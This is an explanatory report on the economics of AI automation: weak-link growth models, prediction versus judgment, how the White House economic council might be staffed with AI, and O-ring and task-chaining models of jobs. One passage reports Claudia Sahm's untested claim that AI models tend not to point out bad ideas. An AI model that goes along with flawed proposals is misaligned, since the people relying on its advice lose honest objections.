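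In this model, a firm automates a task when machines and people can do it at the same cost, so the switch itself doesn't raise productivity. The gain comes afterwards, because the task then improves at the machines' rate. To estimate this gain, Jones and Tonetti calculated what would have happened if no more tasks had been automated after 1950 while machines and people kept improving at their historical rates. Capital's share of income, which was 42% in 2023, would have fallen almost to zero, and productivity growth would have lost 1.0 of its 1.2 percentage points, or 87%. Stopping automation in 1987 would have reduced productivity growth from then until 2017 by at least 57% in motor vehicle manufacturing and by 20% in the computer industry.

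The 87% depends heavily on σ and x. At σ = 0.1 it falls to 57%, and at σ = 0.5 it rises to 134%, which means that productivity would have declined without further automation. If Deep Research overstated the pace of automation by a factor of two, machines improve only 0.1 points a year faster than people, down from 3.6, and automation explains almost none of the growth, though Jones and Tonetti give no figure for lost growth in that case. They called the measurement "heroic" and planned to repeat it many times to see how much the ratings vary. Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), a summary of their February talk, puts automation's contribution at "around half" of past growth, so the estimate rose considerably in the weeks before the March draft. In retail trade and the computer industry, machines still improve at least 2 points a year faster than people when the pace of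 automation is halved.

### Two simulations of the future

To project future growth, Jones and Tonetti model an economy that spends part of its output on research. Research produces ideas that make machines more productive, firms automate more tasks, and the extra output funds more research. In one simulation of this loop, machines keep improving 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people, as they have in private business since 1950. In the other, all machines improve as fast as those in the computer industry, 9.5 points a year faster than people.

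At the historical speed, growth rises from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075, and income per person in 2060 is 13% higher than it would have been at constant growth. At computer speed, growth starts at 4.2%, passes 6% by 2030 and is close to 10% by 2040. Income becomes infinite shortly before 2060, which is impossible in a real economy, so the equations no longer apply at that point.

Each simulation has three versions, which differ in what happens to the last few tasks. If people must always do 3% of tasks, growth eventually falls to 0.5% a year, the rate at which Jones and Tonetti assumed people improve. If machines can eventually do everything, growth explodes even at the historical speed, though only in the distant future. In the intermediate version, the fraction of tasks left to people shrinks towards zero but never reaches it. At the historical speed, the three paths look the same for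 75 years, so nobody could tell from growth over the next few decades which path the economy was on.

The two speeds give different results because they imply different values of Φ, which measures the strength of the loop between ideas and output. If Φ is below one, each round of growth sets off a smaller one, and growth settles at Φn/(1 − Φ), where n is the growth rate of the population. If Φ is above one, growth explodes. Jones and Tonetti put Φ at 2.06 for computer speed and 0.95 for historical speed. With a population growing by 1% a year, a Φ of 0.95 implies growth of 19% a year in the very long run, and a Φ of 0.9 would imply 9%. The historical-speed simulation is therefore close to the threshold for an explosion, but weak links keep its growth slow for decades. Weak links also slow the computer-speed simulation, which takes about 40 years to reach infinity. A simpler equation with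 the same Φ and starting growth but no weak links takes 23 years.

The published numbers have changed with each version. At the historical speed, output was 19% above trend by 2060 in the Jones and Tonetti draft of January 2026 and 13% above in the March draft. By May, Jones's slides showed growth reaching 13.0% in the fast simulation, now labelled "Moore's Law Everywhere". According to Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a blog post written after one of Jones's talks, growth reaches that rate by 2040, and the model now uses σ = 0.2. A lower σ weakens the loop, so other parameters must have changed too. In each version, growth accelerates slowly at first and then, if machines can eventually do everything, without limit.

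### How easily one task can replace another

Jones and Tonetti drew their σ of 0.3 mainly from studies of how easily capital replaces labour. A survey of published estimates by Gechert and colleagues (2022) found an average of 0.3, Young (2025) found values around 0.4 to 0.5, and Oberfield and Raval (2021) found 0.5 to 0.7. Jones and Tonetti argued that σ between tasks must be lower than these figures. When capital becomes cheaper, firms use more of it in the tasks machines already do and also give machines some new tasks. The estimates include both responses, while σ between tasks describes only the first.

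That reasoning holds inside the task model, but the studies cover all kinds of capital, including buildings and vehicles, and mostly modest price changes. They provide little evidence about what happens when one input becomes a thousand times more plentiful. Some estimates of substitution between whole occupations are above one. An occupation is a much larger unit than a task, and customers can often get what they want from a different occupation, for example by making a phone call instead of a visit. If σ between occupations were above one, unlimited output from a few of them would raise total output without limit.

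There may also be no single σ for AI. *AI and Scale* (Lashkari, Li and colleagues, 2026) models AI as having a fixed cost for each task, the cost of training or adapting a model, plus a small cost per use. Large firms can spread the fixed cost over more uses than small firms can, so the elasticity between labour and AI in the model depends on the scale of production. The paper applies the model to computer vision.

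Jones and Tonetti also cite the share of US income that goes to owners of computers. It rose from about 3.7% to 4.3% during the dot-com boom of the late 1990s and has since fallen to 3.0%, even though computers are now widely used. Prices fell faster than use grew, as expected when σ is below one.

The size of the fall suggests a different value of σ. In the standard formula, an input's share of costs changes in proportion to its relative price raised to the power 1 − σ. Suppose, for illustration, that computing became 100 times cheaper relative to other inputs while its share fell from 4.3% to 3.0%. Then

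1 − σ = ln(4.3/3.0) / ln(100) = 0.36/4.6 ≈ 0.08,

so σ is about 0.92. A tenfold fall in price would give 0.84. With σ at 0.3, a hundredfold fall in price would have cut the share to less than 0.2%.

Jones and Tonetti's model can accommodate this. Computers took over new tasks as they became cheaper, which kept up their share of income, so the 0.92 reflects both that spread and a lower σ between tasks. The late-1990s rise in the share has the same explanation, or it may only reflect a burst of spending on equipment. Either way, the computer share is good evidence that the combined elasticity was below one, but not that it was near 0.3. The previous section's estimates of between one and two for AI also mix new uses with old ones and cover a far shorter period.

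A low σ means that an economy gains little when machines get better at a fixed list of tasks. The combined elasticity applies when that list can grow. If it stayed near 0.9 however cheap the input became, the right-hand column of the table would be the relevant one. But it would stay there only while there were more tasks for machines to take over, so the outcome depends on how fast machines can take over the tasks that people still do.

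### Whether people will keep the slow tasks

Most critics of the weak-link account accept the arithmetic but reject the third premise, that people will go on doing some of the tasks for a long time. Bayesian Investor expects growth of at least 30% a year by 2040. Jones and Tonetti had named tasks they expected people to do for at least several decades, such as rewiring a renovated building, running a kindergarten class and helping an elderly patient with dementia through a confused night. Bayesian Investor thinks machines will be better than people by about 2030 at whichever of these tasks economic growth requires. σ hardly matters to this argument after that point, because the remaining weak links will be things like energy, which do not depend on human labour.

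The critic bases this partly on the testing organisation METR's measurements of the length of software tasks that AI can complete, and partly on the claim that progress in cognitive work will carry over to physical work. The evidence for cognitive work is strong, since many other benchmarks also show AI quickly matching or beating people. There is much less evidence for the claim about physical work, which is a forecast that general-purpose robots will arrive around the end of the decade. Bayesian Investor also objects that Jones and Tonetti's data end between 2017 and 2023, too early to show what recent AI can do. That is a fair criticism of any projection at the historical speed. The fast simulation partly addresses it, but still assumes that machines improve only as fast as computers did in the past.

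Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, made a more technical case, arguing that little in the model is specific to AI and that a growth economist would have recognised its parts ten years ago. In the model, a single stock of ideas improves every task at once, whereas real firms have a strong incentive to aim their research at whichever task is holding them back. The model doesn't separate ideas about AI from other ideas, so it can't represent AI that improves AI. Coey would also add digital workers, a kind of labour that firms can build, to make up for the slow growth of human labour. The model already counts AI that does a whole task as capital, because people and machines are perfect substitutes within each task. But this AI costs the model's firms the same to build as any other machine, and a separate stock of digital workers could grow faster.

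Coey also doubts that the equation for new ideas will stay the same. In Jones and Tonetti's version,

growth in the stock of ideas per year = q × R^λ × Q^φ,

where Q is the stock, R is research spending, q is a constant, λ is 1 and φ is −2. The negative φ means that new ideas get harder to find as the stock grows. If AI helps scientists search and recombine earlier work, φ may rise, and so may λ if AI helps them direct their effort. A small change is enough to cross the threshold. Φ is proportional to λ/(1 − φ), so raising φ from −2 to −1.8 would lift Φ at the historical speed from 0.95 to 1.02, and raising it to −1 would lift it to about 1.4.

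Crossing the threshold would not by itself make growth explode quickly. In the simple equation without weak links, income becomes infinite after 1/((Φ − 1) × g) years, where g is the starting growth rate. If Φ is 1.4 and growth starts at 2%, that takes 125 years. For an explosion within a few decades, machines must also start to improve much faster across the whole economy, as they do in the computer-speed simulation, or they must soon take over the slow tasks from people. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026), a study of AI in research, describes a model of innovation by Davidson and colleagues in which growth can explode despite bottlenecks if automation advances fast enough.

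Jones's reasons for expecting a slow change are mostly historical. US income per person has grown by about 2% a year for 150 years, while electricity, engines, semiconductors and the internet each automated a great deal of work. Jones suggests that such inventions may have kept growth from slowing, in which case AI could keep it at 2% for a while longer. Electricity and computers took about 50 years to change the economy. Self-driving vehicles completed a desert race organised by DARPA, the US military's research agency, in 2005, and self-driving cars were still spreading more than twenty years later.

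This record covers technologies that each took over a limited set of tasks, and people always had other work to move to. It is weaker evidence about a technology that might do nearly all tasks, as Jones allows. In the May slides, Jones expected AI to change the world much more between 2015 and 2045 than the internet did between 1990 and 2020.

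## Judgment as the complement of cheap prediction

The weak-link argument requires that people keep some of the tasks, and a 2016 essay by Gans, Agrawal and Goldfarb suggests that these could be tasks that need judgment. They argued that machine learning makes prediction cheap, where prediction means using information one has to fill in information one lacks. Human prediction would then lose value, while human judgment would gain value because people use it together with predictions.

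Ajay Agrawal, Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb divided every activity into data, prediction, judgment, action and outcome. In a visit to the doctor, the X-rays and blood tests are data, and the prediction is what would follow from treatment A or treatment B. Judgment is weighing those results for a particular patient, given their age, family and way of life. As prediction gets cheaper, people also use it for work that nobody had treated as prediction. Programmers could not write a rule for everything a car might meet on a city street, but a system trained on millions of miles of driving can predict what a human driver would do. The three later wrote a book, *Prediction Machines* (2018), and a series of formal models. At least one of them has disclosed a financial relationship that may bear on the research.

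### What counts as judgment

*Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2019) starts from the textbook model of a decision, in which someone chooses an action x without knowing the state of the world, θ, and receives a payoff u(x, θ). Prediction gives information about θ. Judgment is the work of figuring out the payoff function u. Textbooks treat u as known, but here the decision maker has to spend time or effort to learn it.

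Their example is a bank deciding whether to approve a $100 card payment that has a 10% chance of being fraudulent. Approving it costs the bank $10 on average, and refusing it costs 90% of what the bank loses by insulting an honest customer. The bank should approve if insulting an honest customer would cost it more than about $11. Better prediction changes the 10%, but the bank still has to judge what the customer's goodwill is worth.

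Judgment also differs from implementation skill, the ability to carry out a task well, such as drawing a plan or writing clear prose. And it differs from checking, which compares finished work with an existing standard. An economist who confirms the unemployment figure in a memo is checking, while deciding that the president needs to hear about it takes judgment.

When cheap prediction makes judgment more valuable, the people who used to make the predictions may not benefit. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said it was no longer worth training radiologists. Even if a machine estimates a one-in-three chance that a liver mass is malignant, someone must still weigh an unnecessary biopsy against a missed cancer. Agrawal and colleagues left open whether that person would be a radiologist, another doctor or someone in a new kind of job.

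### A model of thinking about payoffs

The 2019 model has a safe action with a known payoff and a risky action whose payoff depends on the state. Suppose a patient has a disease that is equally likely to be type A or type B. Staying on tablets is worth 10 for either type. For each type, an operation is worth either 16 or 0, depending on how the patient weighs pain and lost months against a fuller recovery. Until the patient has thought about it, both values are equally likely for each type, and knowing the value for one type doesn't help predict the other.

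Without the test or thought, the operation is worth 8 on average, so the patient takes the tablets and gets 10. A test that identifies the type changes nothing alone, because the operation is still worth 8 on average. If thought is instant and free but there is no test, the patient chooses the operation only when it suits both types, which happens a quarter of the time, so the expected payoff is 0.25 × 16 + 0.75 × 10 = 11.5. With both thought and the test, the patient chooses the operation whenever it suits the type they have, and the expected payoff is 0.5 × 16 + 0.5 × 10 = 13. The test therefore adds 1.5 to the expected payoff if the patient has judgment, and nothing otherwise.

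In the model, thought takes time. Let λ be the probability that one period of thought settles the question for one type, and δ the fraction of its value that a payoff keeps when it comes a period later. Waiting for an answer then reduces the expected payoff to a fraction

λ̂ = λ / (1 − (1 − λ)δ)

of its full value. The table gives the patient's best expected payoff when δ is 0.9.

| λ | Without the test | With the test | Value of the test |
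|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 10.0 | 10.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 10.0 | 11.8 | 1.8 |
| 0.7 | 10.8 | 12.5 | 1.7 |
| 1.0 | 11.5 | 13.0 | 1.5 |

A patient who thinks very slowly takes the tablets without thinking, so the test is useless. As judgment improves from there, the test becomes more valuable, which is what Agrawal and colleagues mean by complements. Above a λ of about 0.55, further improvement makes the test less valuable. The test spares the patient from thinking about a disease they don't have, and this helps a quick thinker less because they have time to consider both types.

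The general condition for prediction and judgment to be complements is that λ̂ lies below the threshold at which someone without a prediction would find it worthwhile to think through both states. Agrawal and colleagues summarise this condition as judgment being "not too difficult", but that describes only the lower limit, which is a λ of 0.25 in the example. Their proposition gives the upper limit, above which judgment is so easy that improving it makes prediction less valuable.

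"Complements" in this sense is a weaker condition than gross complements. In the two-input economy with σ = 2, the wage rose while the labour share fell. So the model doesn't show that people with good judgment will receive a growing share of income. Their pay also depends on how many of them there are. A reader of the 2016 essay pointed out that displaced programmers and bankers would move into work that needs empathy and push down wages there.

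The 2019 paper also considers a world with many possible states. Suppose a lender receives 100 kinds of application equally often. AI can identify 60 of them precisely, and the lender has already learned and programmed the right response to 40 of those. People judge the other 20. The 40 kinds that AI can't identify get a default response, which a machine can also apply. If better AI identifies 80 kinds, people judge 40. But if the lender has meanwhile learned and programmed the right response to 70 of those 80, people judge only 10. Agrawal and colleagues recognised that more human judgment gives firms more chances to study and program it, so better prediction can raise or lower the demand for judgment.

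### Tools that replace skill

Current AI systems also write, draw and program, and the prediction model has no place for the skill involved in such work. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2025), in *The Economics of Bicycles for the Mind*, named after Steve Jobs's description of the computer, model someone who improves a piece of work in rounds:

- **Opportunity judgment.** The worker notices something worth improving with probability γ. If nothing comes to mind, the work ends.
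- **Implementation.** The worker puts in effort e, which succeeds with probability p(se; θ). Here s is implementation skill and θ is now the strength of the tool.
- **Payoff judgment.** With probability α, the worker knows how to turn a success into a gain of Δ.

If c(e; θ) is the cost of effort, the expected gain from a round is

M = p(se; θ) × α × Δ − c(e; θ),

and the whole process is worth γM/(1 − δγ). A tool raises the probability of success or lowers the cost of effort, and it also makes extra effort less worthwhile. The worker therefore tries less hard but gains more from each round.

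Opportunity judgment always complements the tool, because γ/(1 − δγ) multiplies whatever the tool adds, where γ is the probability that a worker notices the next improvement. Without discounting (δ = 1), the multiplier is 1 for a worker who notices it half the time and 4 for one who notices it four times out of five, so the tool is worth four times as much to the second worker. Payoff judgment complements the tool only if work succeeds more often with the tool than without it. If doctors with an AI assistant reduce their effort so much that their diagnoses become less accurate, the tool is worth less to the doctors who know best what to do with a diagnosis than to other doctors.

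The tool is less valuable to workers with more implementation skill. For one convenient choice of p and c, it adds θ/s to each round, so a worker with half the skill s gains twice as much per round. If people differ much more in skill than in opportunity judgment, a weak tool narrows the gaps between them. A stronger tool widens the gaps again, because people who notice more opportunities use it more often.

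Few experiments separate these abilities. Agrawal and colleagues found that the closest was by Roldán-Monés, who gave ChatGPT to randomly chosen participants in a university debating competition. It made weaker debaters clearer, while stronger ones improved in credibility, rebuttal and argument quality. Agrawal and colleagues interpret clarity as implementation and the rest as judgment, but the debate scores did not measure either directly. The categories also overlap. In writing, payoff judgment includes reading a draft and deciding whether it achieves its purpose, which is close to checking.

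### Ten economists instead of thirty-five

Jason Furman, a Harvard economist, has described how this division of work might look at the White House Council of Economic Advisers, which he chaired from 2013 to 2017. The council has a staff of about 35, including about ten senior economists, many of them professors on leave, and about ten juniors. In *AI Could Do My First Job. Not My Last*, Furman (2026) estimated that about ten people with AI could do most of what the council did when he was chair. He had also been a junior there in the 1990s, writing short memos and tracking data, and thought AI could do 95% of that job under the direction of senior people. The other 5% was assisting the chair on trips.

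This is an informed guess about a hypothetical office. It covers the work the council used to do, and Furman treats what the council should do in future as a separate question. *Economic policy vets see risks in AI overreliance* (Irwin, 2026) reports a reason to expect more work. Casey Mulligan, chief economist at the US health department, built AI tools at two federal offices and found that the offices then needed more economists, because demand for their analysis grew. If ten people can do the work of 35, the council would need the same staff as before only if demand for its work grew to three and a half times its current level.

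Furman's ten would attend meetings, brief the president, testify to Congress, speak to the press and argue with economists inside and outside government. Most of this is contact with people, which is not judgment in the sense of the 2019 model. But the meetings involve judgments about which questions deserve analysis, which findings the president must hear and which proposals to oppose. Jared Bernstein, who chaired the council under President Biden, described a jobs report in those terms. The White House wants to know what the figures mean for its agenda and for the president's trip to Iowa that day. Everyone has the same figures, and the adviser judges how much they matter to this president.

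AI already makes some choices of this kind. In the Technology Policy Institute's interview *AI Wrote a 90-Page Economics Paper Before Lunch, with Jason Furman* (2026), Furman explained how Paperwright, a system he built, had written a paper that morning while he taught a class and had lunch. Given a topic, which may be a single word, Paperwright picks a question, finds the data, writes the paper and sends it to its own referees. Furman still chose the topic, Britain's minimum wage, so the person's opportunity judgment had moved from choosing the question to choosing the topic.

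Claudia Sahm, who worked for Furman at the council, disputes that its judgment comes mainly from senior people. According to 凤凰网's *"用AI换掉20个经济学家"引论战* (2026), a Chinese summary of Sahm's reply in Bloomberg Opinion, the council's most important job is to stop bad ideas. The Nobel laureate Kenneth Arrow considered a memo written there in the 1960s, against widening the Panama Canal with atomic bombs, the most valuable thing he had done. In Sahm's experience, staff on loan from universities or the Federal Reserve objected more often than political appointees because they had less to lose, and junior staff were often the best at noticing problems. Sahm also wrote that AI models tend not to point out bad ideas, but offered no test of this. A council could instruct a model to attack every proposal, but it would still need a person willing to press an objection on the president.

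### How juniors would acquire judgment

Sahm also asked where future senior economists would come from, since Furman's own staff went on to run economic policy at the Treasury and to found the Yale Budget Lab. *The Broken Job Ladder* (Zhang 2026) models that problem. Zhang uses "judgment" more broadly, to mean the ability to act when a problem is undefined and the stakes are irreversible, and assumes people acquire it only by doing routine work under supervision. Before AI, firms needed that work done anyway, so training cost them nothing.

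Suppose a junior costs a firm $60,000 a year and a machine does the same routine work for $5,000. The $55,000 difference is now the price of training. Juniors could pay it themselves by accepting $5,000 a year in return for a well-paid career later, and more would be willing to as seniors became scarce and their pay rose. But a graduate who needs $35,000 to live on cannot accept that wage. The firm would have to contribute $30,000 a year to train someone a rival may then hire, and a manager focused on the short term puts little value on the return. In Zhang's model, the supply of seniors never falls to zero, but it can shrink enough to leave the economy worse off than it would be without AI.

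Zhang considers loans to apprentices, subsidies for verifiable training, and university residencies in which students do firms' routine work under supervision. Students can borrow to pay tuition for the residencies, so a graduate's need for enough income to live on no longer prevents the arrangement.

The council is an extreme case of the poaching problem, since most of its juniors leave for other institutions. A firm would count that as a loss, but a government can count the benefit to the Treasury or the Federal Reserve as a return on its spending. The council therefore has a reason to employ juniors even if Furman is right about what AI can do. This argument depends on Zhang's assumption that juniors can learn only through routine work. Nobody has tested that assumption against alternatives such as having juniors make decisions alongside the chair from the start.

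### Whether a machine can learn a person's judgment

Readers raised the main objection in comments on the 2016 essay. One asked why people should not adopt a system's answer to an ethical question if it can predict how they would settle it. Another noted that predicting the state of the world complements judgment, but predicting what a person would do replaces it. In the essay's own example, a self-driving car predicts what a person would do. The essay's authors conceded that some judgments would become predictions. The 2019 model avoids the problem by assuming that only people can judge, because outside some simple experiments, AI at the time had no way to infer what people value.

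The 2025 paper has the best reply, which is that an automated system works with judgment that someone fixed in advance, whereas a person can adapt to the case at hand. In the model, the system therefore notices only a fraction ρ of the opportunities a person would. Suppose δ is 0.9, and a person spots the next improvement 80% of the time while the system spots it 72% of the time (a ρ of 0.9). Because a missed opportunity ends the work, the small shortfall compounds, and the system has to earn 40% more per round to match the person. Agrawal and colleagues add that better tools make full automation less attractive by making a person's flexible judgment more productive.

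Both parts of the reply rest on assumptions that the objection denies. The first is that ρ cannot exceed one, so a machine can never be the better judge. But Sahm recalls the council making mistakes in the rush to finish the president's nightly briefing book, and a system that had learned an economist's considered views might apply them more reliably than the economist could late in the evening. The second is that better tools help the person but do not improve the automated system, although in practice the same advances would improve both.

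The reply is strongest where there are few past decisions to learn from. A bank has records of millions of card payments and of the customers who left after a refusal, so a machine can estimate even the cost of offending a customer by refusing a payment. Sahm's example from the council is the opposite case. President Obama wanted to know why, seven years into a recovery, nearly half of Americans said they could not find $400 in an emergency without borrowing or selling something. No one had an answer that a machine could imitate, so the staff searched every data set they could find and wrote several memos.

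One kind of judgment would remain with people even if machines could predict it perfectly. A patient's preferences count because they are the patient's, and a president is responsible for a decision whether or not an adviser's software predicted it. But this protects only the role of the person whose decision it is, and few of the council's 35 staff have that role.

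## The tasks left to people within a job

Furman expected AI to take over most of the routine analysis at the Council of Economic Advisers, leaving its economists to brief, testify and argue. In May 2026, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, similarly forecast that if AI automates 90% of a job, everyone will do the other 10%. In *The Last Ten Per Cent*, an essay on that remark, Gans asked when the last tenth becomes a better job and when it becomes a smaller one that fewer people do. The task models in the first section can't be used to answer this because they treat each task separately. In newer models, one person does several tasks and can move the hours saved on one task to the others.

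### Tasks whose qualities multiply

Most of these models build on Michael Kremer's 1993 paper *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development*. An O-ring is a rubber seal, and the failure of one destroyed the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. In Kremer's model, a product takes n tasks, and its value depends on their qualities multiplied together:

Y = q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ.

Each q lies between 0 and 1 and can stand for the probability that the task goes right. Five tasks, each with a quality of 0.9, give an output of 0.59. If one task's quality falls to 0.5, output falls to 0.33, and if it falls to zero, there is no output.

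The formula explains why good workers tend to work together. Suppose a product takes two tasks, and there are two workers of quality 0.9 and two of quality 0.6. If the good workers pair up, total output is 0.81 + 0.36 = 1.17. If each good worker pairs with a weaker one, it is 1.08. In the empiricrafting podcast episode *The classic model that shows why AI exposure could increase wages*, the economists Seth Benzell and Andrey Fradkin judged that this logic fits individual workers best and whole economies worst, because an economy has many ways to work around a weak link.

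In the economy-wide production function with σ below one, each 10% increase in one input adds a smaller percentage to output than the last. In the O-ring formula, a 10% improvement in any task always adds 10% to output, so σ between task qualities is one. Human tasks are a bottleneck in this formula because quality has a maximum. Once machines do four of a job's five tasks perfectly, output equals the quality of the fifth.

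Each task also becomes more valuable as the others improve. If the other four tasks each have a quality of 0.5, raising the quality of the fifth by 0.1 adds 0.006 to output, and if they are perfect it adds 0.1, sixteen times as much. Autor applied this point to automation in 2015, arguing that when machines make some steps cheaper or more reliable, the remaining human steps gain value. *Artificial Intelligence and work* (2022), a review of social-science research, quotes the passage.

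### One worker and five tasks

Gans and Goldfarb (2026), in *O-Ring Automation*, added the worker's time to Kremer's formula. A worker has h hours to divide among the tasks, and the quality of a task is a × the hours spent on it. Imas, in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, lays out the algebra. The firm can rent a machine that does a task with quality θ, at a cost of r per task. If machines do k of the n tasks and the worker splits the day evenly over the rest, output is

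Y = θ^k × (ah/(n − k))^(n − k).

In this example, a job has five tasks and a and h equal 1, so the quality of each task equals the fraction of the day spent on it. Without machines, the worker spends a fifth of the day on each task. The table shows output as a multiple of what the worker produces alone, before subtracting the cost of the machines.

| Tasks automated | Machine quality 0.1 | Machine quality 0.2 | Machine quality 0.5 |
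|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1.22 | 2.44 | 6.1 |
| 2 | 1.16 | 4.63 | 29 |
| 3 | 0.78 | 6.25 | 98 |
| 4 | 0.31 | 5.00 | 195 |
| 5 | 0.03 | 1.00 | 98 |

Giving one task to a machine of quality 0.1 raises output by 22%, even though the machine is half as good as the worker was at each task. The worker now has a quarter of the day for each of the other four tasks, which makes each of them 25% better. These four improvements together multiply output by 2.44, which more than offsets the halved quality of the machine's task. Gans and Goldfarb call this the focus mechanism.

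When m tasks are still done by hand, automating one more raises output if θ is above (m − 1)^(m − 1)/m^m, with 0⁰ taken as 1. The thresholds for the five tasks, from first to last, are therefore 0.08, 0.11, 0.15, 0.25 and 1. The last task is by far the hardest to automate because the worker now spends the whole day on it, and only a perfect machine can match the worker's output.

These thresholds leave out the rent on the machines. Set the worker's original output to 1, and suppose a machine costs 2.5 for each task it does. At a quality of 0.2, no number of machines covers its rent. At 0.23, one machine leaves 0.31 after rent, less than the worker produced alone, but three machines leave 2.0. The firm therefore goes from no machines to three when quality passes about 0.22, even if quality improves smoothly. If competition for workers means that they receive everything left after rent, the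 worker's income at 0.23 is double what it was. Gans and Goldfarb derive both results in general: firms may need to automate several tasks at once, and labour income can rise when automation is partial.

Both results depend on workers being able to use the freed time well. *The Directions of Technical Change* (2026) notes that most models let workers shift effort between tasks without loss. If the worker in the example can't shift any effort, every threshold is 0.2, including the last, and a machine of quality 0.1 halves output instead of raising it. Benzell used basketball as an example. If height stopped mattering, a tall player could not turn height into agility.

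Learning by doing can also delay the gains from automation. *Workflows and Automation*, a Stanford working paper, models jobs in which doing one task makes a worker better at related ones. Automating the first few of these related tasks adds little, because workers keep doing some of them to stay good at the rest. The gains come when the remaining tasks are automated too.

### Average exposure and job losses

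Measures of AI exposure count the tasks in a job that AI could help with. In the best-known study, Eloundou and colleagues counted a task as exposed if access to a language model would at least halve the time it takes. They estimated that about 80% of US workers could have at least a tenth of their tasks affected, and 19% could have half or more. These estimates are not predictions that the jobs will disappear, though people often take "80% exposed" to mean that 80% of a job will be gone.

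That reading assumes tasks are separate, so that automating three tasks out of five removes 60% of the need for workers. In the example, three machines of quality 0.2 raise output per worker 6.25-fold. The number of jobs then depends on how much more customers buy when the price falls. If machines are free, the wage doesn't change and the price falls in line with labour costs, employment is multiplied by 6.25^(ε − 1), where ε is the elasticity of demand for the product:

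| ε | Change in employment |
|---|---|
| 0 | −84% |
| 0.5 | −60% |
| 1 | none |
| 1.5 | +150% |

Gans and Goldfarb conclude that exposure measures overstate job losses when tasks are complements. In this example, that is true only if the price elasticity of demand, ε, is above 0.5. If customers barely respond to price, the focus mechanism increases job losses because each remaining worker produces much more.

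Two jobs with the same average exposure can also differ in how that exposure is spread across tasks. *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of firms by Hampole and colleagues. The study found that higher average exposure reduces demand for labour, but that exposure concentrated in a few tasks can increase it, because workers move to the other tasks. The focus mechanism predicts this result.

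The number of tasks in a job also affects whether automating one of them is worth the investment. Imas considers a firm that would have to spend $10 million to automate one task. If the firm employs 200 people at $100,000 each, and each person has twenty equal tasks, automating one frees time worth $1 million a year, and the investment takes ten years to pay off. If that task is the only one left to people, the firm saves $20 million a year and recovers its investment in six months. Imas therefore worries more about long-haul truck drivers, whose work is mostly driving, than about management consultants, whose exposure scores are higher. A reader of the essay concluded that a job with many tasks, such as consulting, would grow in value until one task was left, and then disappear almost overnight.

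### Steps that are cheaper to automate together

In the O-ring model, the order of the tasks doesn't matter. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) instead treats a job as a sequence of steps in which AI can pass its output from one step to the next. (Two of the five authors work at Microsoft.) A data scientist, for example, could ask AI to fetch the data, analyse it and draft a report, and check only the report. Each unchecked step lowers the chance that the result is right, but saves the time a person would spend doing or checking it.

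If checking the last step takes time t, and AI succeeds at the steps with probabilities q₁, q₂ and q₃, the earlier formula for repeated attempts gives an expected human time of

t/(q₁ × q₂ × q₃).

Their main example has three steps:

| Step | Time by hand | Time to prompt and check one AI attempt | Chance that AI succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 25 | 25 | 0.95 |
| B | 6 | 3.5 | 0.3 |
| C | 8 | 4 | 0.9 |

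If the firm decides on each step separately, a person does A and B and AI does C, which takes 25 + 6 + 4.4 = 35.4. If AI does all three and the worker checks only the end of C, an attempt succeeds about a quarter of the time, and the expected time is 4/0.2565 = 15.6. The firm therefore automates step B even though a person does it in about half the time AI would need for that step alone. Task models usually assign each task to whoever does it more cheaply, but that rule fails here because B comes between two steps that AI does well.

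The example assumes that checking the end of a long chain takes no more time than checking one step. If the check took 9.1 instead of 4, the chain would save nothing over the separate arrangement. A mistake in the data may be hard to see in a finished report, so the saving depends heavily on how quickly people can catch errors made early in the chain.

The order of the steps can determine whether a firm uses AI at all. Suppose a job has four steps. Two cost 6 each to do by hand and 3.5 to check, and AI succeeds at them only 30% of the time. The other two cost 8 each by hand and 6 to check, and AI succeeds at them 70% of the time. If the two kinds alternate, the cheapest plan is to do everything by hand, for a total of 28. If the two steps that AI does fairly well are next to each other, AI can do both with a single check per attempt, and the total falls to 24.2.

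The time saved therefore rises unevenly as AI improves. Demirer and colleagues trace a job with two steps, like B and C above, as AI quality rises from 0 to 1. Below 0.5, the firm uses no AI and the job takes 14 units of time. Between 0.5 and 0.92, AI does only the easier step and the time falls slowly to 10.3. Above 0.92, the firm chains both steps and the time falls to 4 when AI is perfect, so most of the saving comes from the last 0.08 of improvement.

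The authors tested the model on O*NET, the US Labor Department's database of about 18,000 tasks in more than 850 occupations. They used Anthropic's data on conversations with Claude to identify the tasks that people do with AI. O*NET doesn't record the order of tasks, so they asked a language model to supply it. They also used 525 business processes whose steps practitioners had documented in order.

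- **Runs of AI steps.** AI did 1.45 consecutive steps on average in occupations and 1.16 in business processes. Both figures were higher than in 1,000 random shuffles of the same data.
- **Neighbouring steps.** In comparisons within groups of similar occupations or similar activities, a step was 4 to 6 percentage points more likely to be done by AI if the step next to it was. Steps two places away made no clear difference.
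- **Scattered steps.** Business processes in which the steps suited to AI were more scattered used less AI, given the same share of exposed steps. The authors found no reliable effect for occupations, although in the February 2026 version of the paper Demirer and colleagues had reported one.

The results fit the model, but they are weak evidence for its central mechanism, the saving from chaining steps. Neighbouring steps often need similar abilities, so AI could do both even without that saving, and comparing similar activities only partly rules this out. The data also don't show whether anyone checked the output between steps. The evidence on scattered steps comes only from the business processes, where each step had to be matched to the most similar O*NET task, and only 4% of the steps were counted as done by AI.

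### Expert and inexpert tasks

A worker whose job has become more productive may still earn less if many more people can now do it. In *Beyond Job Displacement*, Autor and Thompson (2026) set out a framework based on the expertise a job still requires after automation. They define expert tasks as problem-solving and decision-making tasks that need specialised knowledge and training. Automating the less expert tasks leaves work that fewer people are qualified to do, so wages rise and employment falls. If the expert tasks are automated instead, more people can do the job, so wages fall and employment can rise.

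Harford (2025), in *Whose job is safe from AI?*, describes how computers changed the work of accounting clerks and inventory clerks. Both used to spend much of their time doing arithmetic, compiling tables and spotting discrepancies, and computers took over those tasks. Accounting clerks were left with problem-solving and unusual cases, and their wages rose. Wages fell for inventory clerks because the automated work had been the most skilled part of their job.

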